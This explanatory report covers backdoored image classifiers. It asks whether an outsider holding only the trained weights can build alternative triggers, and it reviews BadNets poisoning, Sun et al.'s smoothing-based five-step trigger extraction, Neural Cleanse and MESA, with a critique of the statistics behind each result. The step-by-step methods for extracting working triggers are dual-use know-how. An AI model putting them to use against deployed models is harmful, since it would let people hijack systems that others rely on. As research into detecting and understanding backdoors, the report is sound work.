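# Alternative triggers in backdoored models: can an outsider with only the trained model take control of it?

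## What is a backdoored model, and who is assumed to be able to use it?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a pattern on an image, a phrase in a text, or a change to the whole input, such as a slight warp. The backdoored model behaves normally on every other input, so a user who tests it on ordinary data sees nothing wrong. Researchers first built backdoors into image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes, and most work on triggers still concerns them.

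The person who plants a backdoor knows its trigger, and people who write about backdoors have usually assumed that nobody else can use the backdoor. But Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) argued in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* that anyone with the trained model can build new triggers that work as well as the original or better. If they are right, more people could use a hidden backdoor against anyone who downloads a model or pays someone else to train one.

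### Planting a backdoor through the training data

A classifier is trained to sort photographs into pandas and airplanes. An attacker with access to the training data stamps the same small coloured patch on some of the panda photographs and changes their labels to "airplane", leaving the rest of the data unchanged. Training then runs as usual, adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels. The patch is the only feature of the altered photographs that goes with the label "airplane", so the model learns to respond to it. The trained model then labels almost any panda with the patch an airplane, including pandas that were never in the training data. This kind of tampering is called data poisoning, and airplane is the backdoor's target class.

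Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the stamping step as

x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

where x is the clean image, p is the pattern, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Training then minimises the sum of two errors: the error on clean images with their true labels, and the error on stamped images with the target label. Neither part of that sum penalises the model for responding to some other pattern as well.

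The standard version of the attack comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). It assumes a user who sends a network's design to an outside trainer and gets back the trained weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, and so accepts the model only if it is accurate enough on held-out data. A malicious trainer therefore has to pass that check and still make the trigger work. Gu and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and trying all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honest model's, and images with the trigger missed the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

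They then backdoored a detector of US traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The detector classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. To test the attack outside the dataset, they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

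Attackers have since found less conspicuous methods. In clean-label poisoning, they alter only the images and leave the labels correct. This typically takes more poisoned examples, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who never changes the weights of a medical imaging model. This attacker publishes a backdoored prompt, a short string of learned numbers that adapts the model to a task, and waits for a hospital to use it.

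### Measuring a backdoor

Two figures, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), describe how well a backdoor works. Suppose the test set holds 100 pandas and 100 airplanes, none with a patch. If the model labels 190 of the 200 correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%. If it labels 92 of the 100 pandas as airplanes once they carry the patch, the ASR is 92%. Some researchers stamp the patch on every test image, including those already in the target class, here airplanes. If the model still labeled all 100 patched airplanes as airplanes, the ASR counted this way would be 192 out of 200, or 96%.

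Applying a trigger to a clean model, meaning one without a planted backdoor, gives a baseline for its ASR. When Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) did this in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, the ASR was about 10% on a dataset with ten classes and about 1% on one with a hundred, roughly what chance would give. Original triggers often score well below 100%. On one ten-class model, a BadNets-style patch reached 97.3%, while a trigger that warps the image slightly reached only 60.3%. This range matters when comparing a new trigger with the original, because a weak original is easy to beat.

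### Features, adversarial examples and PGD

A classifier works in two stages, which Abad and colleagues write as f = g ∘ φ. The first stage, φ, turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise it. The second stage, g, is the final layer, which turns the features into a score for each class. A trigger works by changing the features. For example, a trigger patch on a picture of a panda moves the picture's features into a region that the final layer maps to "airplane". Because φ compresses many pixel values into far fewer numbers, quite different pictures can have similar features.

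Someone can also make a model err without a backdoor. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, by optimisation against a model, so that the model gets it wrong. A person would still recognise a panda in an altered picture of one. Gu and colleagues distinguished adversarial examples from backdoors by their origin, since adversarial examples exploit bugs in models nobody has tampered with, whereas an attacker inserts a backdoor. The distinction is less clear from the outside. Sun and colleagues point out that a panda picture with the trigger patch added is itself an adversarial example for the backdoored model, provided the definition allows a change as large as the patch.

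The perturbation budget is the largest change to an image that still counts as slight. The most common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8, about 3% of the range, and 32/255 allows about 12.5%. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a small ℓ2 budget can allow a big change in one place if the rest of the image stays the same. A bright patch covering a hundredth of the image exceeds any small ℓ∞ budget, while faint noise over the whole image may stay within it. Budgets under different norms are therefore not comparable, and a success rate is hard to interpret without its budget.

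The usual way to search within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the benchmark attack. It starts from the clean image, often with a little random noise, and repeats one step:

xₖ₊₁ = Π [ xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) ]

Here L is the model's error on the true label y, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the error fastest. The attack moves every pixel by a small amount α in that direction. If a pixel's total change then exceeds the budget, the projection Π reduces it to the limit. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as airplane, instead changes the pixels to lower the error on that label. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final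 error values clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but this was a conjecture they did not prove.

### One trigger for all inputs, or one for each

The BadNets patch is a universal trigger, one fixed pattern that works on many inputs. Nguyen and Tran built a backdoor with sample-specific triggers, which a second network generates separately for each image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the model assigned images stamped with their own pattern to the target class 99.3% of the time. When an image was stamped with a pattern made for a different one, the model still gave the correct label in 88.2% of cases. This is because their training, unlike that of BadNets, explicitly penalized the model for responding to the wrong trigger, using images with mismatched patterns and their true labels.

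Anyone can print a universal trigger on a sticker and put it on a stop sign, but a sample-specific trigger requires a fresh computation for each input and some way of altering that input before the model receives it. Basic PGD produces sample-specific changes. A universal trigger does not by itself prove that a model has a backdoor. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single, barely visible patterns that make ordinary classifiers mislabel most natural images. Those patterns only had to cause some error, which is easier than making the model assign every input to one chosen class.

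### What the outsider has to work with

In this report, the original attacker is whoever planted the backdoor, and an outsider is anyone who can use the trained model but knows neither the original trigger nor the training data. An outsider's options depend a good deal on what kind of access they have to the model.

An outsider with the full weights, such as anyone who downloads an open model, can compute exact gradients, run projected gradient descent (PGD) and read the model's features. NIST calls this "gray-box" access because it reserves "white-box" for attackers who also know the training data.

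An outsider learns less from a hosted model that returns a score for every class, but can still estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change.

Other services return only the answer. *STEP* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in audio models, describes this as standard for most real-world prediction services. Even so, an attacker can locate the boundary between two classes by trial and error, or train a substitute model on the service's answers and attack the substitute. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used a substitute against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With 800 queries to each, they produced inputs that Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.2% of the time and Google's 88.9%. Those figures are for ordinary adversarial examples and count any wrong answer as a success, so they show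 that returning only the answer gives weak protection, but not that outsiders can find backdoor triggers this way.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the outsider could be a customer of a cloud service. But their search for triggers uses the model's gradients, which such a customer does not normally get, so their evidence applies most directly to models whose weights outsiders can obtain.

### The assumption and the claim against it

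Gu and colleagues described the trigger as a "secret, attacker-chosen property" of the input. The word "secret" covers two ideas. The first is that ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor, which their experiments support well. The second is that nobody can use the backdoor without learning the trigger from its owner. Their experiments did not test this second idea, which Sun and colleagues set out to examine. Sun and colleagues call it an implicit assumption, which seems fair because writers more often imply it when describing backdoors than argue for it.

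One reason for the habit is that a trigger, like a good password, is hard to guess. A colour patch of 30 by 30 pixels contains 2,700 values, each with 256 possible levels, so nobody will find the right combination by guessing. The comparison weakens once the outsider has the weights, because they can use gradients to work out how to bring a wrong guess closer, whereas a password system only reports whether a guess is right. The outsider also doesn't need the exact patch if other patterns also work.

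The claim that outsiders can take control comes in three strengths, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

- **Some working trigger.** An outsider can find a pattern that produces the planted behaviour, possibly a copy of the original. This alone would end the original attacker's monopoly.
- **A different trigger.** An outsider can find a pattern unlike the original, an alternative trigger. A defender who blocks the original patch, or trains the model to ignore it, may then still be exposed. How different it has to be is partly a matter of definition. Abad and colleagues require only that the new trigger not coincide with the original in the input and that it push the features into the same region. Read literally, that would admit the old patch shifted by one pixel.
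- **A better trigger.** An outsider can find a pattern with a higher ASR than the original. Sun and colleagues make this claim in their paper, where they write of triggers "as effective as or more so than" the planted one. The comparison is fair only if the two triggers have similar budgets, and it impresses less where the original was weak.

A trigger that outperforms the original might be a cleaned-up copy of it rather than a different trigger. All three versions also need a control, because even clean models have adversarial examples. A trigger found by optimisation is evidence about the backdoor only if the same search does markedly worse on a model without one.

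Researchers sometimes call such a loss of exclusivity transferability. In this sense, control of a backdoor passes from the original attacker to other people while the model stays the same. More commonly, transferability means that one attack works on several models. Papernot and colleagues measure it by counting how many inputs crafted to fool one model also fool a second. Khan and colleagues use the word this way when they move a trigger and its prompt, unchanged, from one medical model to another. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) also uses it this way, for backdoors that pass from a language model to a student model trained on its outputs. Abad and colleagues computed their alternative triggers separately for each image and each model, and they leave open whether a trigger found on one backdoored model would work on another.

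## How did the first study build new triggers from the model alone?

Sun and colleagues take the role of an outsider who has the trained weights and some ordinary test images, and who wants a patch that makes the model classify other images as the target class. They make the model resistant to noise, generate adversarial examples against that version, and have a person cut a trigger out of the results. They first published the study in 2020, presented it at a workshop in 2021, and then revised it to add a comparison with an earlier way of generating triggers.

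Sun and colleagues call this "breaking" a poisoned classifier rather than a defence. With ordinary adversarial examples, the attacker adapts to a model the defender has already committed to, whereas a backdoor attacker has to commit first, and whoever receives the model can then study it for as long as they like. They conclude that anyone who thinks their own backdoor would survive such study has to demonstrate it.

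### Why ordinary adversarial examples look like noise

The obvious first step is to run PGD on the backdoored model. In practice, pushing a picture of a panda away from the class "panda" adds some grain to the picture, rather than the coloured patch that the model has learned to associate with "airplane". *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) shows that the same happens in ordinary networks without backdoors, where even with a large budget the altered image takes on no recognisable features of its new class.

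On a clean image, PGD spreads its changes thinly over the picture because this usually raises a class's score more than concentrating them in a patch would. As a rough example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. For small changes, the score changes by about the sum, over all values, of the gradient times the change. Suppose the gradient has size 0.001 everywhere and the attack shifts every value by 0.01 in the helpful direction. The score then rises by about 1.5. If the attack instead uses the same ℓ2 budget on a patch of 30 by 30 pixels, it can shift each of the 2,700 values there by about 0.075, and the score rises by only 0.2. The patch would work better only if the gradient there were more than seven times as strong as elsewhere. A clean image has no trigger for the model to respond to, so there is no particular reason for the gradient to be that strong. The spread-out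 changes fool the model, but the outsider cannot see anything in them to copy.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, unlike ordinary networks, have gradients that follow features a person would also notice, such as edges. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. An attack on such a network has to make a visible change, and the change tends to resemble the target class. A backdoored model has learned to accept the trigger as a sign of that class, so the change can resemble the trigger too. But people who plant backdoors do not normally train their models to be robust, so the outsider has to add the robustness afterwards.

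### Randomised smoothing and Denoised Smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a more robust one by taking a vote. It adds random noise to the image many times, asks the classifier for a label each time, and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = argmax_c P[ f(x + δ) = c ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here f is the original classifier, g is the smoothed one, and δ is Gaussian noise of strength σ, added independently to each pixel value. A larger σ makes g more robust but less accurate.

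*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a proof that no change below a certain ℓ2 size can alter the vote. If the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, the safe radius is

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of about 1.28, and a vote of 99% to 1% gives about 2.33.

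Smoothing has a side effect that matters for finding triggers. Kaur and colleagues found that smoothed networks have perceptually aligned gradients, even without training on adversarial examples. At a noise level of 0.25, an attack on the smoothed network scattered bits of the target class over the picture, and at 1.00 it tended to paint a single coherent object. Sun and colleagues chose 1.00 for this reason. An intuitive explanation is that the smoothed network's gradient is an average over many noisy copies of the picture. Fine grain that helps on one copy does nothing on the next and so cancels out, while a block of solid colour survives the noise. Kaur and colleagues said that the root cause was unclear. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) later found that the alignment peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and then declines, so adding more noise does not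 always make the picture clearer.

The vote is only useful if the classifier can label noisy images, and ordinary classifiers mostly cannot. The usual remedy was to train the classifier on noisy images from the start, which an outsider holding someone else's finished model cannot do without changing the thing they want to study. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, solved this by putting a second network in front of the classifier to clean the image up:

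g(x) = argmax_c P[ f(D(x + δ)) = c ]

D is the denoiser, and the classifier f is unchanged. In the simplest version, D learns to minimise the average of ‖D(x + δ) − x‖², the squared difference between the cleaned image and the original. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Salman and colleagues found that a standard network was provably correct against any change of ℓ2 size up to 0.5 on 4% of images without a denoiser and 33% with one. A network trained on noisy images reached 52%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes how researchers have since used diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, as ready-made denoisers.

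Sun and colleagues used a published ImageNet denoiser of the simplest kind, trained without the backdoored models. They wanted the smoothed model only for its gradients, not for the proof.

### The attack in five steps

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Put the denoiser in front of the backdoored model and smooth the combination with noise at σ = 1.00.
2. Take clean test images and run PGD against the smoothed model, with an ℓ2 budget of 20 or 60. The search only pushes each image away from its true class, so the outsider does not have to know the target class.
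3. Look through the altered images for small regions of dense colour that do not belong in the picture.
4. Make a patch, either by filling a square with colours taken from such a region or by cropping the region out whole.
5. Paste the patch onto other clean images and run them through the original backdoored model. If most of them land in one class, the patch is a working trigger.

For the second step they used an attack from Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Nobody can compute the smoothed model's output exactly, so the attack estimates it from m random draws of noise and looks for the image x′ within the budget that maximises

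−log [ (1/m) · Σᵢ F(D(x′ + δᵢ))_y ]

F is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class y. Because the average is inside the logarithm, this is an attack on the smoothed model as a whole. Averaging the logarithms instead would search for an adversarial example of the unsmoothed model that withstands noise, and earlier attacks of that type had not worked well. Sun and colleagues used 16 draws of noise and 100 steps. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 60 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image would shift every value by about 15% of its range, which would be easy to see. The outsider does not need to hide these images, since they are only material for building triggers.

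Sun and colleagues first tried this on classifiers that separate pandas from airplanes, with airplane as the target class. They had backdoored one classifier with a 30-by-30 square of random colours and another with a Hello Kitty picture of the same size. The altered panda images from both models had conspicuous blotches of colour, which became more saturated at the larger budget. Those from a clean model had far fewer blotches. The blotches also appeared when the trigger had always been in the same corner or in the centre during training.

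The third step relies on a person inspecting pictures. Sun and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for someone deciding whether to deploy a model, since the time spent looking costs far less than training and running the model. They also argue that any automatic detector of suspicious regions would itself have adversarial examples, so an attacker could design a backdoor to evade it. The first argument is sound for a careful buyer, but the second seems weaker because an attacker can also design a trigger to look unremarkable to people.

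Someone choosing a region by eye can also pick the wrong one. In one model from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and backdoored classifiers, the images with the clearest colour patterns had all moved to the target class. Images from another class had dense black regions, which Sun and colleagues attributed to the search imitating an ordinary class. The fifth step is meant to catch such mistakes, since a patch made from an irrelevant region should fail when pasted elsewhere.

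### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment used six backdoored classifiers. Sun and colleagues planted the random-colour square with three attacks: BadNets, Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks (HTBA) and the clean-label backdoor attack (CLBD). They used each attack on one panda-or-airplane classifier and one classifier with five randomly chosen classes. HTBA, from the 2019 paper of the same name by Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, keeps the trigger out of the training data. The attacker takes a correctly labelled picture from the target class and changes it slightly, by up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, until its internal features resemble those of a different picture with the trigger on it. The model then learns to link those features with the target class. CLBD also leaves the labels correct, but uses adversarial examples as the poisoned images.

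For each classifier, Sun and colleagues show eight new triggers, all the same size as the original. Their summary gives only the best of the eight. The table also includes the average and the number that beat the original, both calculated from their individual results.

| Backdoored classifier | Original trigger's ASR | Best new trigger | Average of the eight | New triggers above the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
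| BadNets, two classes | 91.60% | 98.80% | 88.2% | 5 |
| HTBA, two classes | 94.00% | 99.80% | 92.1% | 5 |
| CLBD, two classes | 90.00% | 93.80% | 82.0% | 2 |
| BadNets, five classes | 72.60% | 89.20% | 75.3% | 5 |
| HTBA, five classes | 74.55% | 82.30% | 63.8% | 1 |
| CLBD, five classes | 58.95% | 67.90% | 55.0% | 3 |

On every classifier, at least one of the outsider's triggers scored higher than the planted one. In the revised version, Sun and colleagues also compared their method with earlier work that models a whole distribution of possible triggers, and found theirs more scalable and efficient. When they repeated the BadNets attack with ten classes, the original trigger had an ASR of 59.71% and the best new one had 70.78%, though only two of the eight new triggers beat the original. Clean ImageNet classifiers still labelled most images correctly when patches made in the same way were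 added.

A colourful trigger is easier to spot because bright blotches stand out on a panda, so Sun and colleagues also planted a black-and-white trigger, which shares the panda's colours. No obvious blotch appeared this time, but black regions tended to have straight horizontal or vertical edges. The researchers raised the budget to 100 and cropped pieces out of the altered images anyway. Two of these crops reached 88.60% and 83.00%, compared with 75.80% for the original trigger. Both look like noisy texture and don't obviously resemble the black-and-white patch.

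This is Sun and colleagues' best evidence that an outsider can find a different trigger rather than just a rough copy of the original. But it comes from one two-class classifier, and they judged the difference by eye. They did not check whether the crops and the original trigger produce similar features inside the model.

### Results on models that other people had backdoored

In the ImageNet tests, the people looking for triggers had planted the backdoors themselves and knew what the patches looked like. That knowledge could have influenced which region they chose, even if they tried to ignore it. The TrojAI models are a better test in this respect because other people built them and did not release the exact triggers.

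The workshop paper shows two new triggers for each of ten backdoored TrojAI models. The better one reached 100% on six of the models and at least 83.5% on the other four. Crops usually did better than plain-colour patches, in one case by more than 50 percentage points. This suggests that a trigger's effect depends partly on how its colours are arranged, and that the colours alone are sometimes not enough.

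An outsider could therefore produce the planted behaviour most of the time in each of the ten models. Without the original triggers for comparison, these figures can't show whether the new triggers worked better or worse.

Sun and colleagues also tested the method with five participants, who each marked 50 TrojAI models as clean or backdoored. Two used an interactive tool that showed adversarial examples of the smoothed model and let them build and test patches. They were right 94% and 90% of the time. Two others used the same tool with ordinary adversarial examples and scored 66% and 82%. The fifth used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the model's answer, and scored 54%.

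The most informative result is the gap between the two versions of the tool, because it isolates the effect of smoothing. Participants averaged 92% accuracy with smoothing and 74% with ordinary adversarial examples. But only two people used each version, and the two with ordinary adversarial examples differed by 16 points. Participants with either version tried to attack the model to decide whether it had a backdoor, and the accuracy figures measure how often they decided correctly, not how often their triggers worked.

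### Were the new triggers more effective?

The 48 new triggers in the table have an average ASR of 76.1%, compared with 80.3% for the six originals, so a typical new trigger was a little worse than the planted one. The results varied widely. Twenty-one of the 48 beat their original, but two of the triggers for the five-class HTBA model had less than half the original's ASR. In the claim that a new trigger can be "as effective as or more so than" the original, "as effective" fairly describes what an outsider can expect after trying several patches, while "more so" depends on the best patch alone.

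The test sets were small, so some of the gains could be chance. Sun and colleagues used 50 images for the two-class models and 200 for the five-class ones. They probably pasted each trigger at ten random places on every image, as Saha and colleagues did, whose code they used. That would explain an ASR of 91.60%, which is 458 out of 500 results, whereas 50 single tests could give only even percentages. Ten copies of the same image are likely to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample is somewhere between 50 and 500.

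For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n independent tests, the standard error of the difference is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

and a difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be luck. The largest gain in the table is that of the five-class BadNets model, 16.6 percentage points. Counting only the 200 images, the standard error is 3.8 points, so the gain is more than four standard errors and chance is a poor explanation. The smallest gain is 3.8 points, on the two-class CLBD model. With 50 images the standard error is 5.4 points, larger than the gain itself. Even if all 500 results were independent, it would be 1.7 points and the gain would only just pass the usual threshold.

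The remaining four gains range from 5.8 to 8.95 points. Each is between 1.7 and 1.9 standard errors if each image counts as one sample, and more than five if each trigger placement does. Counting only images probably overstates the error, because both triggers were tested on the same kind of image, and images that are easy for one would be easy for the other. A proper test would compare the two triggers image by image. Based on the published percentages, only the five-class BadNets gain is clearly larger than sampling error under any reasonable count, and the CLBD gain is doubtful under most.

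Reporting the best of eight triggers also inflates the result. If all eight had a true ASR of 90% and each were tried on 50 images, the highest score would be 5 or 6 points too high on average. With 500 independent tests per trigger, it would still be about 2 points too high. This effect alone could produce the CLBD gain and a good part of the gains on the other two-class models, but not the 16.6-point gain. Choosing the best trigger on one set of images and reporting its ASR on another would avoid the problem.

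Choosing the best patch is a realistic part of the threat, because an outsider with the weights and some images can try eight patches and keep the one that works. The scores in the table differ by far more than luck would explain, so some patches really are much better than others. However, the original attacker could also have tried several patches, and Sun and colleagues used a single square of random colours as the original without searching for a strong one. They therefore compared the best of eight patches drawn from the finished model with one patch chosen before training began.

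### Weak originals

Some of the planted triggers also worked poorly, succeeding only 59% to 75% of the time on the five-class models. The training set-up may be part of the reason. For BadNets and HTBA, Sun and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its final layer, g in the notation used earlier, so the first stage, φ, could not learn to detect the patch precisely. The final layer could only reweight features that the network had learned for other purposes, and other colourful patches might well activate the same features. A model trained from scratch on poisoned data might learn a stronger and more specific trigger.

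The two CLBD models may have been easier to attack than an ordinary model. Sun and colleagues got the CLBD attack to work on ImageNet only when they started from adversarially robust networks, which already have the readable gradients that smoothing is supposed to supply.

*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, also found triggers by attacking a smoothed model, but automated the search. The weaker the original trigger was, the more the new one improved on it. On an HTBA model, the original worked only 54.00% of the time and the new trigger 88.20%. A single-pixel original had an ASR of 79.73%, compared with 99.53% for the new trigger. A nine-pixel original already worked 99.29% of the time, and the new trigger was about level with it at 99.50%. On a TrojAI model whose original trigger never failed,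 the new one reached only 88.00%.

These figures are also the best of eight settings for each starting image, and they compare triggers that change the image by different amounts. The single-pixel trigger changes an image by about 1 in ℓ2 norm, while the search could change it by up to 5 or 10, which gave the new trigger a large advantage. On the HTBA model, the original trigger had the advantage because it changes an image by about 25, but the new trigger did better with at most 10. The HTBA result is a more convincing case of an outsider improving on the original attacker, though the original trigger was again weak.

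### Limits of the method

Sun and colleagues tested only patch triggers. A backdoor can also respond to a warp of the whole image or to a photographic filter, neither of which leaves a coloured region to crop. Sun and Kolter report that their later method does not work on these backdoors either. They suspect that the ℓ2 budget is the cause, since a search that adds a limited amount of colour to an image is well suited to finding patches but not warps. Finding non-patch triggers would require searching over a different kind of change.

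The other limit the researchers acknowledge is that the method relies on human judgement, though they present this as partly a strength. A person has to decide which blotch is suspicious and where to crop, and two people may decide differently, which makes the success rates hard to reproduce exactly. Relying on judgement also leaves the amount of searching unmeasured. The workshop paper shows eight triggers for each ImageNet model but does not report how many others the researchers made and discarded.

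## Can the search for triggers be automated?

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter needed a person to pick out the suspicious blotch, but a program can do the whole search. Trigger inversion adjusts the pixels of a possible trigger, much as training adjusts a model's weights, until the model shows backdoor behaviour. The best-known method appeared in 2019, a year before their study. Defenders developed it to detect and remove backdoors, but it also produces a working trigger that anyone can paste onto an image.

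### Neural Cleanse: the smallest patch for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the smallest patch that sends all images to a given class, repeats this for every class, and checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest. The idea is that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a model call every panda, dog and truck an airplane normally takes a large change to each picture. If a small planted patch does it, the smallest change that works on all of them can be no bigger than that patch. The other classes have no such shortcut, so they normally need larger changes.

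The patch has the same form as in the stamping formula for BadNets, with a mask m and a pattern p. For a class t, the search solves

min over m and p of: average of L( f(x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m), t ) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The average runs over clean images x. L is the model's error when t is treated as the correct answer, so it is small when the model classifies the stamped images as t. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the patch's size, and λ sets how much weight size gets. Wang and colleagues let the mask take any value between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can adjust it in small steps.

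1. Stamp the current patch on a batch of clean images and run them through the model.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective and move m and p slightly in the direction that lowers it.
3. Adjust λ so that the patch shrinks while more than 99% of the images still land in t.
4. When the patch stops improving, record its size and start again with the next class.

The last stage is a test for outliers. Suppose a ten-class model needs masks of size 12, 70, 80, 85, 95, 105, 110, 120, 125 and 140, and the 12 belongs to "airplane". The median is 100. The distances from it are 88, 30, 20, 15, 5, 5, 10, 20, 25 and 40, and the median of those distances is 20. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 29.65, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a normal distribution. Airplane's anomaly index is 88 / 29.65 = 2.97. Wang and colleagues flag any class with an unusually small mask and an index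 above 2, so they would flag only airplane, since no other class has an index above 1.35.

They tried this on six backdoored models and their clean versions. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The test also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face-recognition model.

The test can miss a larger trigger. If airplane had needed a mask of 45 in the example, its index would have been 1.85 and the model would have passed. On traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the test missed planted squares larger than 14 by 14. It also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 sign classes had their own backdoors, because small masks were no longer unusual. Even then, the search recovered the right trigger for every backdoored class, so a failed outlier test is not much of an obstacle for someone who only wants a working trigger.

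### How close is the recovered trigger to the original?

The next table gives the sizes of the original and recovered triggers, measured by the sum of the mask. The first four models have BadNets backdoors. The last two come from Trojan Attack, an earlier method that designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons in an already trained model.

| Model | Original trigger's ASR | Original size | Recovered size | Recovered as a share of original |
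|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.20% | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.03% | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.9% | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.6% | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

On the BadNets models, the recovered patch was a fuzzy trigger, an altered copy of the planted one. It appeared in the same place and looked roughly similar, with some pixels missing and some in odd colours. On the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered patches appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different, so they were alternative triggers, found before Sun, Agarwal and Kolter made their argument. Wang and colleagues suggested that a model may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, so the planted pattern may not be the most effective one. The penalty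 on size also removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need.

They also compared the triggers' effects inside the model by measuring the activation of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the backdoor. Both triggers activated these neurons. On the traffic-sign model, the recovered trigger raised their average activation 87% as much as the original did, but on Trojan Square it raised it only 40% as much, so the two triggers are far from equivalent there.

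All the recovered triggers had an ASR above 97.5%, compared with above 97.0% for the originals. Wang and colleagues describe the recovered triggers as more effective, but these figures are minimums across six models, and the originals already had little room for improvement. More impressively, the recovered triggers roughly matched the originals while changing less of the image, in one case less than a tenth as much.

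The searcher needs the model's weights and a set of clean images, but does not need to know the trigger's size. Wang and colleagues mostly used the training images, which an outsider would not have, but they report that test images work about as well.

### One poisoned model, many triggers

If the recovered trigger differs from the original, a defender who disables one may leave the other working. This happened when Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons in one layer of the Trojan Square model, starting with those that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's ASR fell to 10.1%, but the original's was still 87.3%. Retraining the model on stamped images with correct labels lowered the original's ASR to 3.7%.

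Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, found that retraining could be unreliable as well. They planted a 3-by-3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier and repeated the search from different random starting points. The recovered triggers varied widely and formed a continuous set. They concluded that a model generalises from the trigger used in training, so the original is one point in a region of working triggers.

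To map that region they needed a program that generates many triggers. Image generators normally learn from examples, but nobody has a collection of working triggers to learn from, including the original attacker. Their method, MESA, instead trains a small network G to turn random noise z into triggers by minimising

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α · H

F is the average probability that the backdoored model gives to the target class on images stamped with the trigger. H estimates how varied G's triggers are. Once a trigger's score passes the threshold β, the first term is zero and improving the trigger gains nothing, so the search spreads out instead of converging on the best trigger. The triggers bunched around a few points with α at zero, and spread so far with α at 10 that their average ASR dropped. Training separate networks with β at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 gives roughly nested regions, with the most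 effective triggers in the smallest.

The region could also consist of separate pieces. A model trained on a checkerboard trigger responded to the checkerboard, to the same checkerboard with its colours swapped, and to some patterns in between. The swapped version differs from the original at every pixel, so it is hard to dismiss as a slightly blurred copy. Qiao and colleagues also report that many recovered triggers had a higher ASR than the original. This matters less here than the variety of the triggers, because the originals already averaged 98.7% and the average gain could be at most 1.3 percentage points.

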